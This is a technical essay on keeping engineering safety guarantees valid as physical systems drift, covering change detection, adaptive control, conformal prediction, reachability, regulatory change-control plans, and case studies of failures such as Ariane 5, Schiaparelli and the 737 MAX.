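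The designers of Auto GCAS therefore measured when pilots would want to pull up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Starting this late keeps false alarms rare, but it leaves at most 1.5 seconds of margin for errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the model of the aircraft.

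## Keeping a guarantee valid when the physical system changes

A safety margin that is large enough when a car is new may become too small as the car ages. Suppose new brakes decelerate the car at 4.8 m/s² and lose 1% of their strength every month, and the safety proof requires at least 4.0 m/s². After $n$ months the brakes deliver $4.8 \times 0.99^n$, which falls below 4.0 soon after month 18. The distance needed to stop from 10 m/s grows by less than 13 cm each month, so no single month's change is alarming. A ModelPlex monitor, which checks each measurement against the conditions of the proof, might not raise an alarm until the brakes are too weak.

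*Drift* is a change in the plant or its surroundings after engineers have fitted the model. Wear happens slowly and usually in one direction. Load can change with every trip and weather within minutes, but both tend to return to earlier values, so data from last winter may help this winter. When a garage replaces a part or installs a software update, engineers know the date and can test the car before it goes back on the road. Other road users are harder to model because they respond to the controller. If drivers learn that an autonomous car always yields, more of them may cut in front of it, and a controller redesigned for this traffic may change their behaviour again.

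### Detecting a change

*Sequential change detection* checks after each measurement whether the data still come from the original distribution. The classic method is CUSUM, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write as

$$M_n = \frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\cdot\max(M_{n-1},\,1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability density of a measurement before the change, $p_1$ is the density after it, and $M_n$ is the evidence for a change after $n$ measurements. The maximum prevents a long period without change from counting as evidence against a later change.

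Suppose the car makes one hard stop a day and measures its deceleration with Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.3 m/s². To detect a fall from 4.8 to 4.5 m/s², CUSUM multiplies the evidence $M$ by $e^{(4.65-x)/0.3}$ after a reading of $x$. Successive readings of 4.5, 4.4, 4.8 and 4.3 bring $M$ to 1.65, 3.79, 2.30 and 7.39.

If the alarm threshold is 1,000, false alarms come on average at least 1,000 stops apart, or almost three years. To see why, imagine that before every stop a new gambler arrives with 1 dollar and bets that the brakes have changed. If they haven't, the bets are fair, so after $n$ stops the gamblers together own $n$ dollars on average. $M_n$ is the fortune of the richest gambler, which can't exceed what they all own together. So it takes at least 1,000 stops on average for any gambler to reach 1,000 dollars.

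A high threshold also delays real alarms. After a fall to 4.5 m/s², each stop adds 0.5 to the logarithm of $M$ on average, and $\ln 1000$ is 6.9, so detection takes about 14 stops. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), no method with an average of at least $\gamma$ measurements between false alarms can have a shorter average delay, for large $\gamma$, than about

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D},$$

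where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per measurement after the change. Raising the threshold to a million makes false alarms much rarer and only doubles the delay to 28 stops. If a leak suddenly reduces the brakes to 3.5 m/s², two stops are typically enough to trigger the alarm at 1,000, but the car may hit a wall on the first.

For the brakes that wear by 1% a month, the alarm usually comes within five months, which leaves more than a year to replace them. This works only if the detector keeps comparing the brakes with new ones. If a garage resets the reference value every month, the detector has to find a fall of 0.048 m/s², which takes about 540 stops, but there are only 30 before the next reset. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a similar problem in methods that rank each new value among all earlier ones. Data from after the change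 enter the comparison group and make later data look normal. The remedy it describes is to compare new values with a fixed reference set.

CUSUM in this form needs both distributions. Shin and colleagues generalise it to cases where engineers know much less, such as only the limits of a measurement and its average before the change. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests a model's predictions of the next state directly, without assuming that the real process stays the same over time. This comes close to continuously testing the premise that the plant conforms to the model. But even after a prompt alarm, the engineer doesn't know how strong the brakes are now.

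### Updating the model while keeping the limits

The simplest way to follow a changing parameter is to *forget* old data gradually, for example by giving each reading 99% of the weight of the next one. With the worn brakes and daily stops, the estimate has a standard error of 0.02 m/s², but it lags about 99 stops behind, which makes it about 0.16 m/s² too high. With 90% instead of 99%, the error from the lag falls to 0.014 m/s², but the standard error rises to 0.07 m/s². Neither estimate comes with a guarantee unless the engineer knows an upper limit on how fast the brakes change.

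Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2017), in *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems*, assume such a limit. Their controller keeps a set of possible parameters and repeats four steps:

1. Widen the range that each old measurement allows by the largest change that could have happened since.
2. Keep only the parameters that fit all these ranges and the newest measurement.
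3. Plan a sequence of inputs that respects every limit for all the remaining parameters, including their possible future changes.
4. Apply the first input of the plan and start again.

Suppose measurements of the brakes' deceleration are off by at most 0.3 m/s², and the true deceleration changes by at most 0.05 m/s² per month. If the measurement two months ago was 4.9 m/s², the true value was then between 4.6 and 5.2, and must now be between 4.5 and 5.3. If today's measurement is 4.6, the true value must also be between 4.3 and 4.9. Both ranges apply, so the brakes now deliver between 4.5 and 4.9 m/s².

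If tomorrow's reading is 3.9 m/s², no value fits, and the engineer knows that an assumption was false. Tanaskovic and colleagues suggest treating an empty set as a sign of an abrupt change and restarting from the widest plausible range. This may come too late for the car, which needs 11.1 m to stop at 4.5 m/s² but 13.9 m at 3.6 m/s², the lowest value the new reading allows.

Faster drift can also produce a non-empty set that excludes the true value. If the brakes lost 0.1 m/s² per month and went from 4.7 to 4.5, readings of 5.0 and 4.6 would both be within the error limit, but the algorithm would report a range of 4.6 to 4.9. Tanaskovic and colleagues consider a limit on the rate of change reasonable, since adaptive control works only if the plant changes more slowly than it responds to inputs. Brakes wear slowly enough, but driving onto ice can change a car's braking in a fraction of a second.

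The third step is *model predictive control*, and its safety proof has to show that a controller with a valid plan now will also have one at the next step. The proof in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) requires each parameter set to lie inside the previous one, so that the rest of the old plan remains valid. Drift can make the set grow. A car that is 12.5 m from a wall can stop if its brakes deliver at least 4.0 m/s², but if that lower limit falls to 3.9 m/s², the car needs 12.8 m and no valid plan exists. The controller therefore has to allow for future drift. Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty*, likewise assume a known maximum rate of change.

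Planning for every parameter in the set can also be too restrictive. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) reports that in a simulated drone flight around obstacles, an earlier robust method could no longer find a plan once the parameters were uncertain by 6%, although the test was meant to cover more than 50%. The newer method plans with a single estimate and worked even when its initial estimate was off by a factor of two, but it doesn't plan for the worst case in a set.

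### Safe operation hides the change

These methods also need *excitation*, meaning inputs varied enough to identify the parameters. If a car never brakes harder than 2 m/s², its braking data provide almost no information about whether it could reach 4 m/s². Feedback can also hide brake wear. If the controller presses the pedal harder to keep deceleration at 2 m/s², the car's motion looks the same with new and worn brakes, and the difference shows only in the pedal pressure.

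Without new hard stops, the parameter set keeps widening. With a drift limit of 0.05 m/s² per month, a lower limit of 4.5 m/s² falls to 4.0 after ten months. The car then has to keep a longer distance or make a test stop on an empty road. That test carries little risk for a car, but an engineer can't push a power grid close to its limits to see whether they have changed.

Gaussian process methods treat time in a similar way. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for tuning a system whose safe settings change. Its kernel relates measurements by time as well as by setting, so old data count for less. With a bell-shaped kernel and a time scale of six months, the standard deviation of the prediction at a setting is 17% of its original value one month after an exact measurement there, and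 80% after six months. Settings that nobody has tried recently can therefore drop out of the set that the algorithm classifies as safe.

The method doesn't have to detect changes explicitly, and it stayed safe in a case study with gas compressors. But a limit on the function's norm now also limits how fast the function can change. With the same kernel at height 1, a norm of at most 5 means the function can't change by more than 5/6 per month. Engineers have as much difficulty justifying the limit on the norm here as they do for a system that doesn't change.

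### Correct on average over time

*Adaptive conformal inference* needs no limit on the speed of drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the prediction interval after every observation. If $\alpha$ is the target error rate, the method uses its own working value $\alpha_t$ to compute the interval and updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

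where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. An error lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next interval. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss. This keeps $\alpha_t$ between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and adding up the updates then gives, for any data whatsoever,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right| \leq \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

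With a 10% target and the paper's step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, the right side is $181/T$, so the error rate is at most 28% over the first 1,000 predictions and 11% over the first 18,100. In a test on stock prices, the method kept its error rate near 10% over two-year windows, while intervals with a fixed $\alpha_t$ failed during the 2008 financial crisis.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the errors can all come on icy days. With a starting value of $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the interval becomes infinite only after 23 errors in a row, and a car that relied on the interval to keep its distance could crash at the first error. An infinite interval is correct but doesn't narrow down the stopping distance at all. The update also requires the true stopping distance after each prediction, which a car that avoids hard stops doesn't observe.

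Later versions react faster to shifts. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds errors over shorter periods without knowing the size of the shift, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also corrects earlier residuals. The second method's long-run guarantee still comes from the same update rule and doesn't show that the system is safe at each moment.

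### Reusing an old proof

When the estimated parameters change, engineers may not have to redo the proof. A worst-case proof for decelerations of 4 to 5 m/s² also covers 4.2 to 4.6. If the lower limit falls to 3.8, the formula for the stopping distance still holds, and the engineer only has to insert the new number, which raises the distance from 13.5 m to 14.2 m. A reachable set computed for specific numbers is harder to reuse. CORA took 152 seconds for a car following a planned path, which would be acceptable for monthly updates to account for wear but much too slow for responding to a wet road.

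Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, recompute a guarantee by starting from the old result. For example, a shield marks all the states from which a robot can't avoid a crash. If the robot's brakes become weaker, every marked state is still unsafe, so the algorithm can keep the marks and look only for additional ones. If the brakes become stronger, some old marks may no longer be necessary, and keeping them makes the robot overly cautious but not unsafe. For the continuous systems they study, they prove that the new result is always conservative, and exact for many common problems. They demonstrated the method on a ten-variable drone model whose mass and disturbances changed.

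*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) combines this idea with two others: splitting the system into smaller parts and adapting the grid. The combined method updated safe sets at least ten times faster than earlier work.

Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, instead compute reachable sets in advance for different parameter values, and the system looks up the right one during operation. This suits sudden changes, provided that engineers included the parameter that changes. On an ordinary grid with 100 values per parameter, each additional parameter makes the computation 100 times as large. The system also needs an estimate of the current parameter value, and an error in that estimate can make it select the wrong set.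 All three methods were tested in simulation.

### Flights with damaged drones

Hardware tests show that drones can adapt to substantial damage. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025), an operator hit the propellers of a hovering drone with a wooden stick. In two other flights, software stopped a motor while the drone followed a figure-eight at 1 m/s. The drone detected the failure and switched to a different control scheme. It spun rapidly but stayed within 0.32 m of its path in one flight and 0.34 m in the other. These tests included real fault detection, but two flights provide little evidence about how often recovery fails.

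The drone in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) kept learning during flight. After propeller damage, it updated its model and adjusted its speed along the path, so it didn't have to fly as cautiously all the time as it would with a controller designed for the worst case. Until the update is complete, though, such a drone is flying with a model of an undamaged propeller.

In attitude-control experiments on a quadcopter, the controller from *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) stayed within its limits on states and inputs while it adapted. It computed each plan in at most about 5 ms, which shows that predictive control with adaptation can run fast enough on a real drone. *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (Al Lawati and Akhtar, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a drone that loses a rotor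 stays on its path, but it tests the controller only in a physics simulator.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators face a related problem when manufacturers retrain software that is already in use. In the United States, a manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its submission for a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

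*IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that a 2022 law explicitly authorised the FDA to accept such plans. The FDA's current guidance on them for devices with AI is final and dates from August 2025. The FDA planned to finalise its guidance for other devices in fiscal year 2026, but on 8 September Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) described it as still a draft. Use of the plans is limited so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 machine learning-enabled devices the FDA cleared or approved in 2024.

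A predetermined change control plan resembles a disturbance set because it covers only changes within limits that the manufacturer states beforehand. In *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (August 2026), IMDRF, an international forum of regulators, also expects a mechanism to block any change that does not meet its preset criteria.

As with the brakes, the choice of reference matters. If each version may be 2 percentage points less accurate than the last, accuracy can fall by 10 points over five updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for overall accuracy, which prevents such a decline. Results for subgroups of patients were compared with the previous version's.

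These plans authorise changes that the manufacturer makes. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the software's input can change without any software update, and only monitoring after release can detect the effect. Devices based on generative AI may also depend on another company's model, which can change. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper on such devices that the FDA published on 18 August 2026 sets no requirements, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 October.

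## Certified systems that failed because an assumption about the environment was false

Unchanged software can become unsafe when engineers use it in a new environment. In several well-documented accidents, a system worked as specified but met conditions that its designers had ruled out. Most of these systems had passed tests or certification, and none had a proof covering the whole system. But test results, like proofs, carry over to real use only if the assumptions about the environment are true.

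### Software from a slower rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. Two identical *inertial reference systems* measured its orientation and motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had never caused such a failure.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traces the accident to the conversion of a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin. This was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number overflowed after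 about 37 seconds.

The overflow destroyed Ariane 5 only because of how the system handled errors. The designers had assumed that errors would come from random hardware faults, so the software shut down the affected unit and relied on the backup. But the backup ran the same software and had failed 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that didn't exist. The calculation that overflowed had no use after lift-off. Engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown.

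Before the Ariane 5 launch, the project ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, but used simple software models in place of the two inertial units. Engineers had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they considered the units fully tested already. Those tests had not used Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the units' specification. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the trajectory of the actual flight and reproduced the failure.

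### Brakes that waited for the wheels

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. The aircraft was in working order and had a valid certificate of airworthiness. An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and *ground spoilers*, panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reversers and spoilers are dangerous in the air, so the software allowed them only after sensors indicated a landing. The spoilers could extend only if both main landing gear legs carried at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels on both spun at more than 72 knots. For the reversers, the software checked only the load on both legs.

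*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes a landing that met neither condition at first. Other pilots had reported sudden changes in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The crew banked to the right against the crosswind, and the right wheels touched the 2,800 m runway 770 m from its start. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight. The left leg didn't register contact until nine seconds and 755 m later.

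The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The crew could not override the conditions. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

The aircraft would have needed about 310 m more runway to stop. A rough calculation, which ignores the time the brakes need to take effect, suggests that it would have stopped just before the end of the runway if it had slowed at the same average rate from first contact. The landing conditions therefore probably mattered, but the commission attributes the accident to the crew's decisions, because they continued the landing when they could still have climbed away. It lists the aircraft's design as a contributing factor and recommends that the manufacturer study an emergency override. An override would have helped in Warsaw, but it could also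 let a crew deploy the reversers in flight by mistake.

### Two landers with the wrong altitude

Schiaparelli, a European test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. Engineers had simulated its descent many times under randomly varied conditions. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry report, identifies two false assumptions. The engineers' parachute model left out the pulsing of the canopy at supersonic speed. On Mars, the lander swung under its parachute faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The engineers also assumed that the sensor's overload signal would last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted longer, and nobody had tested it after the sensor was delivered.

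During the overload signal, the software assumed the lander was rotating steadily at the highest measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. At 180° per second, for example, 15 milliseconds of this would add less than 3° to the estimated angle. But the actual error reached about 165°, so the software estimated that the lander was almost upside down.

The software then multiplied the distance measured by radar by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. For a lander 3.7 km above the ground, this gives

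$$3.7\ \text{km} \times \cos 165^\circ \approx -3.6\ \text{km}.$$

Schiaparelli's software wrongly calculated that the lander was below ground level, so it released the parachute and switched off the landing thrusters after three seconds, the shortest time allowed. The lander fell the remaining 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 because the lander's software rejected correct altitude measurements. The software was designed to ignore the altitude sensor if its reading differed too much from the software's own estimate, as a protection against a broken sensor (ispace, 2023). When the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground fell away by about 3 km and the measured altitude rose sharply. The software rejected this measurement and those that followed. When its estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was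 still about 5 km above the Moon. The lander continued down at less than 1 m/s until it ran out of fuel and fell.

ispace originally planned to land on a plain with few craters, according to SpaceNews. It moved the landing site to inside a crater after the critical design review of February 2021. It ran numerous landing simulations before the flight, but they didn't adequately include the terrain along the new route.

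Both landers had a check that detected the disagreement between their sensors. Schiaparelli's software used the radar anyway after five seconds, because landing without it was impossible, while the software on ispace's lander stopped using its laser altitude sensor. The radar and the laser were right, and the estimates based on motion sensors were wrong. But relying on the radar would not have been enough to save Schiaparelli, because its software combined the correct distance with the wrong angle.

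Tolker-Nielsen recommends checks for physically impossible values, such as a negative altitude or a fall from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. The check for negative altitude is safe wherever zero means the ground below the lander. The limit on sudden changes needs care because it resembles the rule that caused ispace's software to err at the crater rim.

### An assumption about pilots

The environment of an aircraft's software includes the pilots. The Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators certified in 2017, had a new function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds.

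Boeing had used a simulator to test its assumption about how pilots would respond to an unwanted nose-down movement of the 737 MAX. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that the tests reproduced only this movement and left out the sensor fault that could cause it. A faulty sensor can also trigger a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so real pilots had to find the cause among several alarms.

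On a Lion Air 737 MAX flight in October 2018, one of the two angle-of-attack sensors read about 21° too high. MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, used only that sensor. It repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew eventually lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar fault in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and doesn't activate if they differ too much.

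### A helicopter beyond its design terrain

NASA built the Mars helicopter Ingenuity for up to five test flights within 30 days. The helicopter estimated its motion by tracking features on the ground with a camera, a method designed for flat, pebbly terrain. Ingenuity made 72 flights over almost three years. The last, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop over steep, smooth sand ripples.

About 20 seconds after take-off, just as the helicopter had begun to descend from 12 m, its navigation system could no longer find enough features. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter most likely landed on a slope while moving sideways too fast, and the impact tilted it so abruptly that the strain broke all four rotor blades. The investigators had no eyewitnesses or flight recorder, and other explanations also fit the data.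 SpaceNews reports that Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said at a briefing in December 2024 that steep slopes may also have contributed to the navigation error.

Ingenuity's case differs from the others because the team knew which terrain the helicopter was designed for. By its last flight, it had far exceeded its planned mission. Flying over unsuitable ground was a reasonable risk for an experimental helicopter without passengers, but its 71 earlier flights provided little evidence of how it would navigate over smooth sand.

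### Bugs outside a correct proof

Software can fail even when its developers have proved it correct. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified *distributed systems* (programs that run on several connected computers). They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in or around the unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools.

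Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network would not deliver the same message twice. Its network code didn't ensure this, so a duplicate message could make the stored data inconsistent. Like a guarantee proved in simulation, the proof relied on a model of the environment, in this case an operating system and a network. Fonseca and colleagues also built a toolkit for testing the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

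The security of Wi-Fi passwords depends on a *handshake*, an exchange of four messages in which a device and a router agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had published a proof in 2005 that the handshake keeps this key secret. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed how an attacker could nevertheless read encrypted data:

1. The router sends the third message, and the device installs the key and replies.
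2. The attacker blocks the reply, so the router sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter.

The device combines the key and the counter to produce a sequence of bits $k$, and encrypts a message $p$ as $p \oplus k$, where $\oplus$ means that two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1. After the reset, it encrypts a second message with the same $k$. The attacker records both results and combines them:

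$$(p_1 \oplus k) \oplus (p_2 \oplus k) = p_1 \oplus p_2.$$

The key's contribution cancels out, so an attacker who knows or can guess $p_1$ can calculate $p_2$. The attacker never learns the key, and the theorem remains true. But the proof didn't model when the device installs the key, and its specification didn't require the device to install each key only once. Software updates fixed the flaw by preventing the second installation.

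### Comparing the causes

The table gives a judgement on three questions for each case. Some answers are less certain because the investigators didn't ask exactly these questions.

| Case | Had anyone written the assumption down? | Could a simulation have shown the fault? | Could a monitor have helped in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | The partners had agreed on it, but the code gave no justification | Yes, and one did afterwards | One detected the overflow, but then shut down the unit |
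| Warsaw A320 | Yes, as conditions for braking | Probably, with a fast, one-sided landing on a wet runway | Yes, the cockpit display showed the tailwind during the approach |
| Schiaparelli | Nobody recorded the signal's duration when accepting the sensor | Yes, with a better parachute model and the true duration | Yes, by rejecting a negative altitude |
| 737 MAX | Yes, in the safety assessment | Yes, with the sensor fault and all its alarms | Yes, by comparing the two sensors |
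| ispace lander | Yes, as a limit in the software | Yes, with the crater rim on the route | One detected the disagreement, but rejected the correct sensor |
| Ingenuity | Yes, as the terrain it was designed for | Probably, with images of smooth sand | Doubtful, with about 12 seconds left |
| Verified distributed systems | In some cases | Yes, for most of the bugs | Depends on the bug |
| Wi-Fi handshake | No, the proof left out key installation | Yes, by repeating the third message | Yes, by refusing to install a key twice |

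Writing an assumption down was rarely enough to prevent failure. On Ariane 5, several partners had jointly decided which variables to protect, but Lions reports that the amount of documentation hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The inertial system's specification also omitted the limits within which the software worked, which an engineer could otherwise have compared with the planned trajectory.

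Simulation could have revealed most of the faults, but only if someone had thought to vary the right input. With 20 assumptions, testing each one alone takes 20 simulations, testing every pair takes 190 more, and testing every combination takes about a million. Testing assumptions one at a time would have exposed Ariane's fault, since the correct trajectory was enough to trigger it. The Warsaw crash required high speed, a one-sided touchdown and a wet runway together. Schiaparelli's fault was harder to find, because varying the inputs of its parachute model would not have added the missing physics. In simulations run after the crash, NASA's more detailed model produced overloads of the rotation sensor in a significant number of runs. Even the original simulations had shown that rotation rates above 150° per second were possible, but the engineers didn't examine the worst cases around that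 result.

Three of the systems detected their problem before the crash. Ariane's software caught the overflow, and both landers detected inconsistent measurements. Their designers had planned for broken hardware but not for a false assumption of their own. A monitor therefore needs a response that also works when its diagnosis is wrong. Schiaparelli might have had such a response available, since the inquiry board believed it could still have landed after the sensor overload, for instance by using its radar to work out which way was down.

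### What failures can't show

The table includes only systems that failed, so it can't show how often certified or verified systems fail. An engineer would need to know how many similar systems have operated, for how long, and how many had false assumptions but no accident.

Some systems probably succeed despite false assumptions about their environment. Tolker-Nielsen writes that if Schiaparelli's overload signal had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have found the other root causes. Engineers might then have trusted the incomplete parachute model more on the next mission. Finding a false assumption in a failed system is therefore weak evidence that successful systems have better assumptions.

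Hindsight makes the decisive error look more obvious than it was. According to Lions, reviews in a programme as large as Ariane 5 successfully handle thousands of problems and potential failures. Inquiries seldom describe the problems that reviewers caught, so readers can't tell what share of all the problems they missed.

### Verified systems that have run well

Paris Metro line 14 opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software with the *B method*, refining a logical specification step by step into a program and proving at each step that the new version still met the previous one. The finished software had about 86,000 lines of code. The developers completed almost 28,000 proofs and reported that neither later tests nor the first months of operation had revealed a bug in the proved software. This is their own account, but nine years later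 the software was reportedly still in its first version.

The proof for Line 14 covers the software, but the trains also depend on working sensors and on brakes that are as strong as the engineers assumed. These assumptions are easier to justify on a metro line than on a road. Line 14 runs underground, so no rain falls on the rails, and platform doors make it hard for people to step in front of a train. Its builders could make the environment fit the model, which a car manufacturer can't do with roads.

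CompCert, a verified compiler, provides stronger evidence because outside researchers tested it in the same way as its competitors. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that tests with randomly generated programs had revealed more than 325 bugs in various compilers. Every compiler they tested had at some point produced wrong code without warning. The early errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover. After its developers fixed these, tests using about six years of processor time found no more wrong code. The tests covered only programs that the generator could produce, but the researchers didn't select compilers on the basis of past failures.

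One of CompCert's early errors, like the overflow on Ariane 5, involved a number that did not fit in 16 bits. The proof used a model of the PowerPC processor that set no limit on the size of a number stored in an instruction, although the real processor has only 16 bits for it. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, which converts instructions into machine code, rejected it, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

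## Standards for using simulations as safety evidence

Engineers and regulators have to judge whether a simulation is good enough to support a safety decision. Several organisations have published standards for this judgement, and the standards share three terms. *Verification* checks that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. *Validation* checks how well the model represents the physical system for its intended use. *Credibility* is how far the evidence as a whole justifies trusting the model's predictions for a particular decision.

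*In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains V&V 40, a standard for medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. The standard divides verification into two parts. In *code verification*, engineers run the program on a problem with a known solution and check whether the error shrinks as fast as theory predicts. The simulator of the braking car, which updates speed before position, should have an error proportional to its time step. Cutting the step from 0.1 s to 0.01 s reduced the error from 50 cm to 5 cm, so the program passes.

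*Calculation verification* estimates the numerical error in solving the engineers' actual problem, which usually has no known exact solution. With steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 s, the simulated car stops after 13.0, 13.25 and 13.375 m. Halving the step added 25 cm the first time and 12.5 cm the second. If this pattern continues, the results approach 13.5 m. Unlike validated integration, this method gives only an estimate.

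To validate a model, engineers should compare its output with measurements that were not used to build it. If an engineer sets the modelled deceleration to the average of three real stops, the model will reproduce that average whether or not it can predict a fourth stop. According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019), researchers who model human physiology nevertheless regularly present this kind of good fit as evidence that a model is credible.

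### The V&V 40 method applied to the braking car

V&V 40 ties the amount of evidence to the risk of relying on the model. The FDA follows the same approach in its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). For the car, the steps could look like this:

1. State the *question of interest*, for example "Does the fully loaded car stop within 14 m from 10 m/s on dry asphalt?" Pathmanathan (2024), who presented the guidance for the FDA, advises asking about the real world instead of the model, and avoiding questions as broad as "Is the device safe?"
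2. Define the *context of use*, which is the model's role in answering the question, along with any other evidence.
3. Assess the *model influence*, meaning how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with the other evidence.
4. Assess the *decision consequence*, meaning how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. Influence and consequence together make up the *model risk*.
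5. Set credibility goals that match this risk.
6. Carry out the verification and validation, and judge whether the results apply to the context of use.

The same simulator can need very different evidence in two contexts of use.

| | The simulation picks the loads for track tests | The simulation replaces the track tests at full load |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence | Moderate, because real stops follow | High, because no real stop at full load follows |
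| Consequence of a wrong decision | Someone may die in a collision | Someone may die in a collision |
| Reasonable goal for validation | The model ranks the loads correctly | The model predicts the distance at full load to within a stated error |

Even in the left column the influence isn't low, because engineers who test the wrong loads may miss the dangerous one. The official worked example in ASME (2026) is similar. A simulation identifies the worst-case size of a tibial tray, part of an artificial knee, and engineers then run a physical fatigue test on that size.

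Engineers set the goals by going through a list of *credibility factors*. V&V 40 has 23 of them, according to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*. For each factor, the engineers define levels of rigour and choose one that suits the risk. Pathmanathan gives an example with three levels for the number of test samples: a single sample, several samples but too few to be statistically relevant, and a statistically relevant number. The top level still covers a wide range of sample sizes. An engineer could call either 59 or 299 random stops statistically relevant, although 59 stops support a limit of 5% on the violation probability and 299 support a limit of 1%.

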